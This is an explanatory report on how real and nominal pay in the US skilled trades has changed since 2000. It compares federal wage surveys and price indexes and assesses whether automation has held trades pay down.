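# Real and nominal pay in the skilled trades since 2000, and the part played by automation

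## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The median full-time electrician in the United States earned $701 a week in 2000 and $1,376 in 2025, a rise of 96%, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table of federal survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Consumer prices rose by about 87% over the same period, based on the annual averages in the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), which reprints the national index. Median pay therefore bought about 5% more in 2025 than in 2000. The gain depends on the end year, since the 2024 median of $1,214 bought about 5% less than the 2000 median had.

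Automation is a common explanation for why pay has nearly doubled in dollars but hardly risen in purchasing power. According to the argument in City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market*, wages have stagnated since at least 1980, manufacturing employment has fallen by nearly a third since 2000, and economists often blame technology that lets firms produce more with fewer people. President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers was already attributing slow income growth to technology and global competition in 1995, in a passage that appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*. The institute, a think tank with close ties to American labour unions, rejects the automation part of that account.

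The opposite claim appears in the business press. Fore (2026), in *AI boom is fueling demand for skilled trades*, reported soaring demand for technicians, electricians and heating and cooling workers, "with six-figure salaries to match". Either claim is hard to judge without knowing which workers and what kind of pay it refers to.

### Who counts as a skilled tradesperson

The skilled trades are manual occupations that people learn over years, usually by apprenticeship. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training each year, and most states then require a test and a licence, according to *Electricians*, a career guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (the US agency that measures jobs, pay and prices).

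The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which collects workforce data from large employers, also separates craft workers from other manual workers roughly by length of training. Its *Classification of Employees into Job Categories* defines "craft workers" as the higher-skilled building workers, those who install and repair equipment, and a few production workers whose jobs demand unusual skill and precision. Machine operatives are in a separate category because most of their jobs take no more than several months to learn. Labourers, who need only brief training, are in another.

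The line between craft workers and operatives is blurry in places. The EEOC's *2023 EEO-1 Component 1 Job Classification Guide* (2025) classes machinists, toolmakers and even tyre changers as craft workers, but welders as operatives. Most people consider welders tradespeople, so the figures here include them.

That leaves three groups. The building trades put up and fit out structures. The repair trades install and maintain equipment, from furnaces to production lines. The factory trades make things in plants and workshops. Machinists cut metal parts to exact dimensions, toolmakers produce the dies and moulds that machines use, and welders join metal. The headcounts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey that leaves out the self-employed.

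| Group | Trade | US employees, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Electricians | 757,220 |
| Building | Carpenters | 670,090 |
| Building | Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 465,840 |
| Repair | Car mechanics | 704,640 |
| Repair | Industrial machinery mechanics | 439,640 |
| Repair | Heating and cooling mechanics | 409,670 |
| Factory | Welders | 416,210 |
| Factory | Machinists | 287,050 |
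| Factory | Toolmakers | 56,930 |

Totals for whole groups are rougher. Construction trades employ 4.7 million people, or about 3.6 million without labourers. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs come to 6.1 million, or about 5.5 million without supervisors, and some of those jobs require far less training than an apprenticeship. Machinists, toolmakers and welders together number about 760,000, less than a tenth of the 8.6 million people in production work.

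The best-known evidence for the automation claim comes from factories, but fewer than one in ten American tradespeople work in a factory trade. Even sound findings about machinists may therefore provide little evidence about plumbers.

### Kinds of pay

*Nominal pay* is pay measured in the dollars of the year the worker earned it. The figures of $701 for 2000 and $1,376 for 2025 are both nominal.

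A *price index* tracks the cost of a basket of purchases over time. The main American one, the CPI-U, averaged 172.2 in 2000 and 321.9 in 2025, with the 1982–84 average set to 100. A basket that cost $100 in 2000 therefore cost about $187 in 2025.

*Real pay* is nominal pay divided by a price index, so that it measures what the pay can buy. To put an old wage into 2025 dollars:

real pay = nominal pay × (index in 2025 ÷ index in the year of the wage)

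For the electrician of 2000 that gives $701 × (321.9 ÷ 172.2), or about $1,311, and $1,311 is the number to set beside $1,376.

The choice of base year can make real pay look very odd in dollars, though it does not affect the percentage change. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) reported that hourly pay for residential building workers reached $39.74 in June 2026, up 1.0% in a year, while their real pay fell 2.4% to $11.95. The $11.95 is the same $39.74 expressed in 1982–84 dollars. Real pay fell because prices rose by about 3.5%, more than the 1.0% rise in hourly pay.

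*Relative pay* is a trade's pay divided by a comparison group's pay in the same year. The median for all full-time workers in 2025 was $1,204 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), so electricians earned 1.14 times as much. The median for full-time men was $1,326, and electricians earned only 1.04 times that. The comparison with men is arguably fairer, since men hold about 97% of full-time construction and extraction jobs.

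Real and relative pay don't always change together. By the summer of 2026, average hourly earnings across the economy bought less than they had in February, as the title of Econbrowser's *Inflation Adjusted Average Hourly Earnings below February 2026 Levels* (2026) states. A trade whose pay changed at the same rate as that average would have lost purchasing power but kept its place in the pay ranking.

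Half of workers earn more than the *median* wage and half earn less. The *mean* is total pay divided by the number of workers, so a few very high earners can pull it up. Electricians' median annual wage in May 2025 was $63,190 and their mean was $71,490. Both figures come from the employer survey, which omits overtime. The gap between median and mean explains a good deal of the disagreement about trades pay. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that electricians with specialised knowledge of data centres can make up to $300,000, nearly five times the median. Some may well earn that much, and the best-paid tenth of all electricians earned more than $108,510, but six-figure pay is a poor guide to what the other nine-tenths earn.

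Median pay can also mislead. When a trade recruits many apprentices, its median can fall for a few years even if every existing worker gets a raise, which can make the trade look as if it is in decline. Suppose a firm employs three qualified electricians on $1,300 a week and two apprentices on $700, so the median is $1,300. Everyone then gets a 5% raise, and the firm takes on two more apprentices at the new apprentice rate of $735. Four of the seven workers now earn $735, so the median has fallen by more than 40%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar warning about young workers, noting that when a low-paid group grows as a share of the total, the overall median can fall even as pay rises inside every group.

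### Two meanings of "hollowing out"

People use the phrase to mean two things. One is a fall in the pay of middle-paid workers, either in purchasing power or relative to other workers. The other is a fall in the share of jobs that are middle-paid, which is what economists usually mean by "job polarisation".

Either can happen alone. Suppose two towns have 1,000 jobs each, including 100 for carpenters, who each earn $1,000 a week. Over ten years, prices in both towns rise by 25% and the total number of jobs stays the same.

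In Ashford, builders switch to factory-made wall panels, and only 60 carpenters remain to do the difficult fitting work. They earn $1,350, or $1,080 at the old prices, a real gain of 8%. Carpentry falls from 10% of the town's jobs to 6%.

In Belton, the middle of the job market has not shrunk, since all 100 carpenters still have work. But their pay has risen only to $1,100, which is worth $880 at the old prices, a real loss of 12%.

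A reporter could correctly write that carpentry had been hollowed out in both towns, but evidence of the kind of change seen in Ashford does not prove the kind seen in Belton. The fall of nearly a third in manufacturing employment measures only the number of jobs. It does not show what the remaining machinists earn, or even whether skilled jobs disappeared faster than unskilled ones.

If carpenters' real pay rises by 5% while everyone else's rises by 20%, carpenters can buy more than before, but their pay relative to everyone else's falls by an eighth. Whether their pay has been hollowed out depends on whether the claim is about living standards or about standing relative to other workers, and people who make the claim seldom specify which.

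### Four questions inside the claim

"Automation has hollowed out trades pay" is short enough to sound like one assertion. To test it one has to ask:

1. Did real pay fall?
2. Does housing change the answer?
3. Did demand for the work fall?
4. Did automation cause it?

Whether real pay fell can be calculated, but the answer depends on the trade, the years and the price index. Electricians' real pay fell 5% if the period ends in 2024 but rose 5% if it ends in 2025. The whole difference comes from a 13% jump in the median in 2025, when a government shutdown cancelled the October survey and left the annual figure based on eleven months. It would be unwise to rely much on that jump before another year's data confirm it.

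Housing needs separate treatment because a price index is based on an average household's spending. An electrician who bought a house in 2000 and an apprentice looking for a first home in 2025 can have the same index-adjusted pay but very different housing costs.

Demand for the work means how much of it customers and employers will buy at a given wage. Weak pay does not prove weak demand, since pay can also stall when new workers enter a trade faster than the work grows. Demand can also fall for reasons other than automation. According to Entrepreneur's *Blue-Collar Careers Were Supposed to Be AI-Proof*, a summary of New York Times reporting, job openings for plumbers, electricians, factory workers and similar workers have dropped 40% since 2022. The causes it lists are tariffs, a housing market frozen by high interest rates, and limits on immigration.

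Fortune, meanwhile, cited an analysis of more than 50 million job listings by the recruiting firm Randstad, which found that demand grew by 30% for construction roles and 67% for heating and cooling engineers from late 2022. The two counts evidently cover different jobs, and neither measures pay. Neither account attributes the change in demand to machines taking over tradespeople's work. The gloomy one cites tariffs and interest rates, and the cheerful one cites the construction of data centres.

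Unlike the other questions, the one about automation depends on what pay would have been without the machines, which no survey records. Real pay can fall for many reasons. In 2022 electricians' median weekly pay rose by 5.3%, about twice its average pace since 2000, but their real pay fell by about 2.5% because prices rose by 8.0%. A trade losing its work to machines would be unlikely to get unusually large raises, so inflation is the more likely cause of that year's fall.

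Many people who think pay has done badly accept that this does not show automation is the cause. The Economic Policy Institute holds that employers have suppressed American wages and that automation does not explain this. In a separate report on artificial intelligence, it argued that the technology is unlikely to threaten wages directly, and that the balance of economic power in the labour market matters more.

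Causes can also work together, which makes their effects harder to separate. In Marketplace's *Automation is replacing more workers than outsourcing, study says* (2021), Brad Hershbein, an economist at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, said that employers find it much easier to bring in technology that replaces workers' tasks when those workers have weaker bargaining power, whereas a union might fight it. If he is right, the decline of unions contributed to some of the pay losses caused by automation, and any attempt to give each cause a separate share will be partly arbitrary.

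A rise in real pay also doesn't show that automation did not hold pay down. Pay that rose by 5% over 25 years, or about 0.2% a year, might have risen by 15% without automation. If machines held pay down, pay should have done worst in the trades where machines took over the most work, and the damage should have begun when the machines arrived. Pay in those trades should also have lagged behind that of workers who faced the same inflation, interest rates and loss of union strength but kept their tasks.

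## Choosing a wage series

Tests of that kind need a pay figure for each trade in each year, and the official American sources can differ widely. Between 2024 and 2025, electricians' median pay rose by 13% in one federal survey and by about 1% in another. In a report for the US Congress, *A Comparison of Selected Official Wage Measures*, Weinstock (2023) judged no measure inherently better than the others, because the right choice depends on the question.

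### The main sources

The $63,190 median for electricians comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, the best guide to a trade's current basic rate. Every May and November the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts nearly 190,000 workplaces and collects wages for each occupation. The survey counts straight-time pay, meaning the basic rate plus extras such as hazard pay, production bonuses and tips, but not overtime or shift premiums. It includes part-time employees and leaves out the self-employed, most farm workers and the staff of private households. The annual wage is the hourly wage multiplied by 2,080 (52 weeks of 40 hours), so $63,190 equals $30.38 an hour. The pooled sample covers about 55% of national employment, enough to produce a wage for one trade in one city.

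The weekly medians of $701 and $1,376 come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a household survey. Interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households a month and ask a quarter of them about earnings. People report what they usually earn in a week at their main job before tax, including usual overtime, commission and tips. The weekly medians for each trade cover only employees who usually work at least 35 hours. The survey also records age, sex and education, so it can show how pay varies by these characteristics within a group. Its weaknesses, as Weinstock noted, are that people tend to estimate their earnings and that the sample is smaller than those of the employer surveys.

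The average hourly earnings in monthly news reports come from another employer survey, Current Employment Statistics. The $39.74 an hour for residential building workers is one of these averages. It is a mean of gross pay, without benefits or irregular bonuses, and it omits the self-employed and government workers. The series is useful for spotting recent changes, but it groups workers by industry, not occupation. The average for all construction employees includes receptionists at building firms and leaves out electricians in factories. Only 66% of electricians work for electrical and wiring contractors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Overtime can also raise the average when wage rates have not changed. Someone who works 40 hours at $30 an hour and 10 more at time and a half earns $1,650, or an average of $33 an hour.

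The Employment Cost Index (ECI) tracks what employers pay for an hour of labour, including benefits, while holding the mix of jobs fixed. The weights for that mix come from OEWS, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The ECI covers private employers and state and local government, but omits the self-employed and federal workers. It is the best measure of whether employers are paying more for the same work. However, it is an index rather than a dollar figure, and it covers broad groups, such as installation, maintenance and repair workers, rather than single trades.

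Union pay scales come from contracts rather than surveys. Each contract sets the minimum hourly rate for a qualified worker at the firms that signed it. Apprentices usually earn a rising percentage of that rate, and employer payments into health and pension funds are usually listed separately. Because an influx of beginners does not change the rate for a qualified worker, the scale is a clean record of the price of an hour of skilled work in one place. It does not cover workers outside the agreement. The gap between union and non-union median pay does not measure what a contract is worth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cautioned that the gap also reflects differences in occupation, industry, age, firm size and region.

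### Why two surveys disagree about electricians

The OEWS median for electricians was $62,350 a year in May 2024 and $63,190 in May 2025. Dividing these figures by 52 makes them comparable with the CPS weekly figures.

| Median weekly pay, electricians | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | $1,214 | $1,376 | 13.3% |
| OEWS | $1,199 | $1,215 | 1.3% |

The gap between the surveys grew from $15 in 2024 to $161 in 2025. Most of the long-standing differences between them do not explain that increase.

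Overtime is the most obvious explanation for the gap, since the CPS counts overtime pay and OEWS does not. At $30.38 an hour, with overtime paid at time and a half, about three and a half extra hours a week would raise the OEWS figure for 2025 to match the CPS figure. For 2024, 20 minutes a week would be enough. For overtime to explain the gap in both years, typical overtime must have grown by more than three hours a week in a single year, which is possible in a building boom but is a large assumption.

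Asking workers what they "usually" earn may exaggerate the effect of a change in overtime. If people ask what "usually" means, interviewers tell them to report what they earned in more than half the weeks they worked over the past four or five months. An electrician on $30 an hour, with time and a half for overtime, earns $1,200 in a 40-hour week and $1,560 in a 48-hour week. If the number of 48-hour weeks in the last 20 rises from 9 to 11, the electrician's reported pay rises from $1,200 to $1,560, or by 30%.

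Full-time status explains very little. The CPS median excludes part-time workers and the OEWS median includes them, but almost all electricians work full time, and neither survey changed this rule in 2025.

Small samples matter more. FRED lists 856,000 electricians working as full-time employees in the CPS for 2025, about one in 140 of all full-time employees. If each household in the earnings sample had one full-time employee, the survey would reach roughly 100 electricians a month, or a little over 1,000 in the year, before allowing for refusals. With so few people, the median varies a lot from year to year. It rose by 8.8% in 2012 and fell by 7.0% in 2014, though the typical electrician is unlikely to have taken a 7% pay cut that year. From 2001 to 2024 the annual change averaged 2.4%, and individual years differed from that by an average of three percentage points. The 13% rise is unusual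 even against that variation and is the largest in the series, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Round-number answers may have contributed to the rise in the 2025 median. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates medians by sorting answers into $50 bands, and it warns that a median tends to change slowly while it is in a band where answers cluster at round figures. Forty hours at $30 is $1,200, and the medians for 2023 ($1,195) and 2024 ($1,214) both fall in the band around that number. The 2024 median may therefore have lagged behind actual pay, and the 2025 median may have caught up.

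The missing October survey probably had little effect on average annual pay. Leaving October out would raise the average by 1% only if October pay were about 12% below that of the other months. When the Economic Policy Institute also dropped October from the 2024 data to make the two years comparable, the rise in the number of workers with union representation was 439,000 instead of 463,000. This comparison covers headcounts rather than pay, but it suggests that losing one month does not distort the survey's results much.

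OEWS, by contrast, responds too slowly to changes in pay. The May 2025 estimate pools six rounds of data going back to November 2022, four of which also went into the May 2024 estimate. The Bureau updates the older wages by assuming that pay in each occupation moves like pay in a broader group, so a jump confined to electricians would show up fully only in the two new rounds. If electricians' basic pay had jumped by 13% before both of those rounds, the pooled average would have risen by about 4%.

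Pooling alone therefore cannot explain the gap between a 13% rise in the CPS and a 1% rise in OEWS. Basic rates probably rose by much less than 13% before May 2025, although a rise later in the year would have appeared in the CPS but not yet in OEWS. Most likely, pay rose moderately, perhaps with more overtime, and sampling error inflated the rise in the CPS while pooling muted it in OEWS.

Averaging several years makes the result depend much less on one odd year. The average of the CPS medians rose by 76% from 2000–02 to 2023–25, compared with a 96% rise between the single years 2000 and 2025. Part of that difference comes from the shorter span between the averaged periods.

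### Breaks in the long series

OEWS estimates go back to 1997, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics discourages using them to compare wages across years. It designed the survey to compare occupations and places at one point in time.

The year 2000 is an especially weak starting point. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2000* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001) pooled only two years of data because the Bureau had adopted new occupation codes in 1999. The Bureau used the Employment Cost Index to bring the 1999 wages up to date. Employers reported only how many of their workers fell into each of 12 pay bands, one of which ran from $17.00 to $21.49 an hour. An electrician whose pay rose 23%, from $17.25 to $21.25, would have stayed in the same band.

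The definition of pay has also changed. The 2000 survey counted on-call pay, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) Pay Terms* now excludes it. This matters most in repair trades, where a heating mechanic may be on call through winter weekends.

The occupation codes changed again between 2010 and 2012 and between 2019 and 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* history. Before the 2010 codes, solar panel installers had no category of their own, and employers may have reported some of them as electricians, carpenters or roofers. Solar installers, whose median pay was $53,140 in 2025, earn less than electricians, so moving them to a separate category would tend to raise the electricians' median slightly even if nobody's pay changed.

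The largest change in method came with the May 2021 estimates, when the Bureau began using a model to fill in data for every workplace that it did not sample or that did not reply, typically from ten similar workplaces that did. In 2022 it also began to use exact wage rates where private firms and local governments had supplied them, instead of wage bands. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New estimation methodology* reports that the Bureau recalculated its 2015–2020 estimates with the new model. The recalculated figure is the better starting point for comparing 2016 with 2025, but there is no recalculated figure for 2000.

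A small margin of error does not make wage figures comparable across these breaks. Construction and extraction workers earned a mean of $34,440 in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and $65,360 in May 2025, a rise of 90%. The sampling margin on the 2000 figure is about half a percent either way, but it reflects only the chance involved in which workplaces were sampled. The 90% rise is measured across every change in codes, pay definition and method since 2000.

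The CPS is more consistent over time, since its earnings question has kept the same form since 1994, but nonresponse may bias it. The Census Bureau (2025) matched addresses in the survey's annual income supplement to tax records and found that, in every year from 2020 to 2025, the households that responded had higher median earnings than the full sample, by a wider margin than before 2020. If the monthly earnings question has the same problem and the survey's weighting does not correct it, the CPS overstates pay growth since 2019.

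### What wage surveys leave out

Neither OEWS nor the CPS counts what employers pay towards health insurance and pensions. Benefits have made up roughly 30% of private employers' labour costs in recent years, so omitting them can distort measures of pay growth as well as pay levels. For example, if an employer spends $70 on a plumber's wages and $30 on benefits, a 2% rise in wages and a 10% rise in the cost of benefits will raise the total by 4.4%, but a wage survey will show 2%. Whether the plumber gains from the extra $3 spent on benefits depends on whether it buys better insurance or the same insurance at a higher price.

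Both surveys' pay figures also leave out the self-employed. They held about 7% of the 821,000 electricians' jobs in 2025, or roughly 57,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they often work on homes. The share is generally higher in trades such as carpentry and painting, so the surveys miss a larger share of workers in those trades. But OEWS can count an electrician who draws a salary from their own incorporated one-person business as an employee, while the CPS earnings figures exclude all such owners.

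Cash work is harder to track. The Bureau picks its OEWS sample from state unemployment insurance files, so a builder who pays a crew in cash and files nothing cannot be in it. The CPS could pick up those wages because it surveys households, but only if people are willing to report them.

Neither survey's pay figures account for time between jobs. An electrician on the OEWS median who is out of work for eight weeks of the year earns about $53,500, not $63,190. In a slump, the loss can be severe even as the published wage rises. The number of full-time employee electricians fell by 28% from 2007 to 2010, from 777,000 to 560,000, while their median weekly pay, which excludes those who had lost their jobs, rose by 10%.

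The last large omission from OEWS is money for lodging, meals and tools, though the survey does count pay for time spent travelling to a job. If an electrician on a distant site gets $100 a day for food and a room, the survey leaves out $500 for a five-day week. Much of that only covers costs, but a worker who shares a cheap room can keep part of it. Advertisements for work away from home often include such allowances in the headline pay.

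### When the mix of workers changes

The 2007–2010 figures probably also contain a composition effect, a change in the median caused by changes in who is employed rather than by raises. If firms laid off their newest and lowest-paid electricians first, the median wage of those who stayed would have risen. The same effect probably occurred across the economy in the spring of 2020, when full-time employment fell by 12.6 million between the first and second quarters and the median weekly wage rose by 6%.

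Hiring apprentices has the opposite effect because OEWS counts them in the trade they are training for (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021). The firm in the earlier example gave everyone a 5% raise and went from two apprentices to four, so the apparent change in its pay depends on the measure.

| Measure of weekly pay | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1,300 | $735 | −43% |
| Mean | $1,060 | $1,005 | −5% |
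| Mean, keeping three electricians and two apprentices | $1,060 | $1,113 | +5% |

Only the calculation with a fixed mix recovers the 5% raise that everyone got. The ECI also uses a fixed mix. The distortion later reverses. Once all four apprentices qualify, all seven workers earn $1,365 and the median rises by 86%, even if the firm has not changed its pay scale since the raise.

No real trade changes its make-up that fast, but a smaller shift can still hide a raise of 2% or 3%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta avoids this problem by matching CPS respondents with their answers from a year earlier and taking the median of their individual raises. This excludes new apprentices who had no earnings the year before. As Weinstock pointed out, though, the matched group is older and better educated than the full sample, and the results are percentages with no dollar amounts.

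### Matching the series to the question

The CPS is the better choice for tracking pay by trade since 2000, despite its small samples, as long as the comparison averages several years at each end of the period.

| Question | Source |
|---|---|
| What is a trade's basic rate now, nationally or in one city? | OEWS |
| How has full-time weekly pay in a trade changed since 2000? | CPS, averaged over several years |
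| Has pay in the construction industry turned up or down this year? | Average hourly earnings |
| Are employers paying more for the same jobs, benefits included? | ECI |
| What does a qualified union worker earn per hour in one area? | The local union pay scale |

Some misuses are easy to spot. A figure for "construction workers" in a story about electricians is probably an industry average that includes office staff. An hourly figure far above $30 for an ordinary electrician may be an overtime rate or a union package that adds pension and health payments to the wage. A large one-year change in a single trade probably comes from a CPS median. An annual salary that is an exact multiple of 2,080 is an hourly rate multiplied by 2,080 hours, and few tradespeople work exactly that many in a year.

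Mixing two sources in one comparison causes the largest errors. Electricians' pay appears to rise by 15% from 2024 to 2025 if the 2024 figure comes from OEWS and the 2025 figure is the CPS weekly median multiplied by 52, but by only 0.1% if the sources are swapped.

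## Removing inflation and comparing with other workers

The CPS medians are in each year's own dollars, so a comparison of 2000 with 2025 has to take out the rise in prices first. The formula is short:

real change = (pay ratio ÷ price ratio) − 1

For electricians, the pay ratio is $1,376 ÷ $701, or 1.963. The price ratio, using the CPI-U, is 321.9 ÷ 172.2, or 1.869. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.050, so real pay rose 5.0%.

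An electrician's weekly pay in 2000 was $701, or $1,311 in 2025 dollars. Pay has since risen by 96% and prices by 87%, so the real gain was $65 a week, about 5%. Subtracting one percentage from the other, a common shortcut, gives 9%, which is nearly twice the right answer. The error comes from dividing the $65 gain, which is in 2025 dollars, by the $701 wage in 2000 dollars instead of by $1,311.

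Real pay in 1982–84 dollars, like the $11.95 an hour for residential building workers, is also easy to misread. FRED lists real median earnings of $375 a week for all full-time workers in the third quarter of 2025, when the median in ordinary dollars was $1,214. Real pay had risen 12% since 2000, when the median was about $334 in 1982–84 dollars and $576 in ordinary dollars. Comparing the $375 with the $576 would wrongly suggest that pay fell by a third. Multiplying a figure in 1982–84 dollars by the current CPI-U and dividing by 100 converts it into today's dollars.

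### Which price index

The electricians' 5% depends on the CPI-U. Two other official indexes show smaller price rises, and therefore larger real gains.

| | CPI-U | Chained CPI | PCE index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending covered | What urban households pay themselves | Same as CPI-U | What consumers pay, plus what employers and government health programmes pay for them |
| Source of weights | Household spending survey from an earlier period | Same survey, current spending | National accounts |
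| Switching between kinds of goods | Left out | Included | Included |
| Price rise, 2000–2025 | 87% | 75% | 72% |

The CPI-U reflects the spending of more than 90% of Americans. It leaves out farming families and people in rural areas outside the reach of a city, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The narrower CPI-W covers households that depend mainly on clerical or wage work, which seems closer to a plumber's family. The choice between the two matters little, because from 1982–84 to October 2026 the CPI-W rose by 231% and the CPI-U by 238%.

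Switching between products matters more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index* explains that if pork becomes more expensive and beef does not, some households buy more beef, and their cost of living rises by less than the price of their old shopping list. The CPI-U allows for some switching within a category, such as from one cut of pork to another, but not between categories. It reflects switching between categories only when the Bureau updates the weights, which it has done every year since 2023 and did every two years before that.

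The chained CPI uses spending from both before and after each price change. In Cage, Greenlees and Jackman (2003), in *Introducing the Chained Consumer Price Index*, the Bureau's economists set out the formula, which averages the two spending shares:

log of price ratio = sum, over all items, of (average spending share × log of the item's price ratio)

Suppose a household buys ten pounds of pork and ten of beef, both at $5 a pound. Pork rises to $6, and the household switches to eight pounds of pork and twelve of beef. The old basket now costs $110 instead of $100, a rise of 10%. Pork's share of spending falls from 50% to 44%, an average of 47%, and the formula gives a rise of 9.0%.

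The gap between the CPI-U and the chained CPI widens when prices move in different directions. In 2000, computer prices fell by 22.7% and household natural gas prices rose by 36.7%. The CPI-U rose by 3.4% that year and the chained CPI by only 2.6%. The gap averaged about 0.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2023, which adds up over 25 years.

The PCE index also allows for switching, with a similar formula, but it gives different weights to the same goods. From 2002 to mid-2007 the CPI-U rose 0.4 percentage points a year faster than the PCE index, according to *A Reconciliation between the Consumer Price Index and the Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the PCE index. Almost half of that gap came from the formula. The different weights, mainly on rent, more than accounted for the rest, while the wider coverage of the PCE index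 narrowed the gap slightly.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics never revises the CPI-U after release, so it suits wage contracts and pensions. The Bureau also uses the CPI-U for its real earnings figures. The chained CPI is revised several times and begins only in December 1999, but it measures living costs better over long periods. The Census Bureau (2025) now uses it to adjust incomes from 2000 onward, and federal tax brackets have followed it since 2017.

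The PCE index has the widest coverage, which is a drawback here because it includes the price of health care that employers and the government pay for, while CPS pay excludes what employers spend on health insurance. The index would suit total compensation better than wages alone. The chained CPI is probably the best single choice for trades pay since 2000, and comparing it with the other two indexes would show how much the choice matters.

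### What the trades gained

The table applies the formula to the CPS medians that FRED publishes. The price data are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* and *Chained Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*. The construction and maintenance group includes nearly all the building and repair trades, plus labourers and a few farm, fishing and forestry workers. The machinists' series ends in 2024.

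| Full-time workers | Weekly median, 2000 | Weekly median, 2025 | Real change, CPI-U | Real change, chained CPI | Real change, PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $701 | $1,376 | +5% | +12% | +14% |
| Carpenters | $528 | $1,019 | +3% | +10% | +12% |
| Construction and maintenance group | $582 | $1,101 | +1% | +8% | +10% |
| Machinists (to 2024) | $588 | $1,083 | +1% | +8% | +10% |
| All full-time workers | $576 | $1,204 | +12% | +19% | +22% |

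On these figures no group's real pay fell, but some groups show a loss if the period ends in 2024. Electricians then lost 5% by the CPI-U but gained 1% by the chained CPI and 3% by the PCE index. Carpenters lost 3% by the CPI-U and gained 5% by the PCE index. A reporter could correctly write that electricians' real pay had fallen by 5% or, using a different index and an end date twelve months later, that it had risen by 14%.

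Averaging three years at each end removes much of this instability. Between 2000–02 and 2023–25, real pay for electricians, carpenters and the whole construction and maintenance group each fell about 1% by the CPI-U, but rose about 5% by the chained CPI and about 7% by the PCE index. Machinists, measured to 2022–24, lost 2% by the CPI-U and gained 6% by the PCE index. All full-time workers, measured to 2023–25, gained 10% by the CPI-U, 17% by the chained CPI and 19% by the PCE index.

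The employer survey (OEWS) provides a rough check on the household survey (CPS). The OEWS median for construction and extraction workers was $15.14 an hour in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and $28.63 in May 2025, according to *The State of U.S. Construction Wages (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), a compilation of the same survey by the staffing firm Amtec. That is a rise of 89%, or a real gain of 1% by the CPI-U and 10% by the PCE index. The CPS group shows the same gains to the nearest percentage point. Such a close match is partly luck, since OEWS methods have changed since 2000 and the OEWS figure leaves out repair workers. Still, the match makes it less likely that a quirk of the CPS is hiding a large rise or fall.

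### Stagnant pay or a faulty index

Some economists think much of the apparent stagnation in American pay comes from the price index. In *Introducing the "More Accurate Consumer Price Index"*, Winship (2024) argued that every widely used index overstates the rise in the cost of living, and he built his own to correct for the errors that earlier researchers had estimated. He wrote the paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

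| Real change, 1973–2023 | CPI-U | PCE | Winship's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly wage, production and nonsupervisory workers | +2% | +30% | +61.5% |
| Median wage, men of prime working age | −15% | +9% | +35% |

The second row is the most relevant to the trades because nearly all tradespeople are men. The typical man's purchasing power fell by about a seventh over 50 years according to one price index, but rose by a third according to another.

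Winship's argument about the older data is well supported. Until 1983 the CPI-U counted house prices and mortgage rates in a way that added about 0.66 percentage points a year to measured inflation between 1967 and 1982. From 1978 to the mid-1990s the index gave too much weight to products that were on sale when they entered the sample, so it overstated inflation when their prices went back up. A commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee put that error at 0.24 points a year. Until 1999 the index also made no allowance for shoppers who switched between similar products, such as different kinds of apple, which the commission thought added 0.25 points a year.

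But the Bureau had fixed or largely fixed all of these by the start of 1999, so they can make pay since 1973 look far worse than it was but have almost no effect on measures of pay since 2000. About two-thirds of the gap between the CPI-U and the PCE index over Winship's 50 years had appeared by 2000. Since then, the main known difference has been consumers' switching between categories, which the chained CPI takes into account. The Census Bureau found that between 2000 and 2022 the chained CPI rose 0.29 percentage points a year more slowly than a version of the CPI-U that applies current methods to past years. The PCE index rose 0.38 points a year more slowly than that version.

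Winship's index shows less inflation than either. If we assume for simplicity that his extra correction applied evenly over the 50 years, it would raise electricians' real gain since 2000 from 14% by the PCE index to about 27%. A correction that large has to rest partly on judgements about quality. When a van becomes safer and more reliable at the same price, economists count that as a fall in price, which is right as a measure of welfare. But the electrician's loan payment is the same, so someone asking whether a wage covers the bills may reasonably care less about the improvement.

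Those who see stagnation can also accept the PCE figure and keep most of their argument, since a 30% rise over 50 years is only about half a percent a year. The Economic Policy Institute argues that employers have suppressed wages. Its argument is about what workers could have earned, which no price index can settle. Adjusting pay in the trades with any of the three official indexes shows no large fall since 2000, and a large rise appears only with corrections well beyond the official ones.

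### The path since 2000

Comparing only the first and last years misses several reversals in real pay. This table gives median weekly pay in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the CPI-U, which makes the falls look slightly steeper than the chained CPI would.

| Year | Electricians | Construction and maintenance group | All full-time workers | Group's pay as a share of all workers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
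| 2000 | $1,311 | $1,088 | $1,077 | 101% |
| 2005 | $1,175 | $1,027 | $1,073 | 96% |
| 2009 | $1,285 | $1,079 | $1,109 | 97% |
| 2014 | $1,201 | $1,028 | $1,076 | 96% |
| 2020 | $1,274 | $1,126 | $1,224 | 92% |
| 2023 | $1,263 | $1,058 | $1,180 | 90% |
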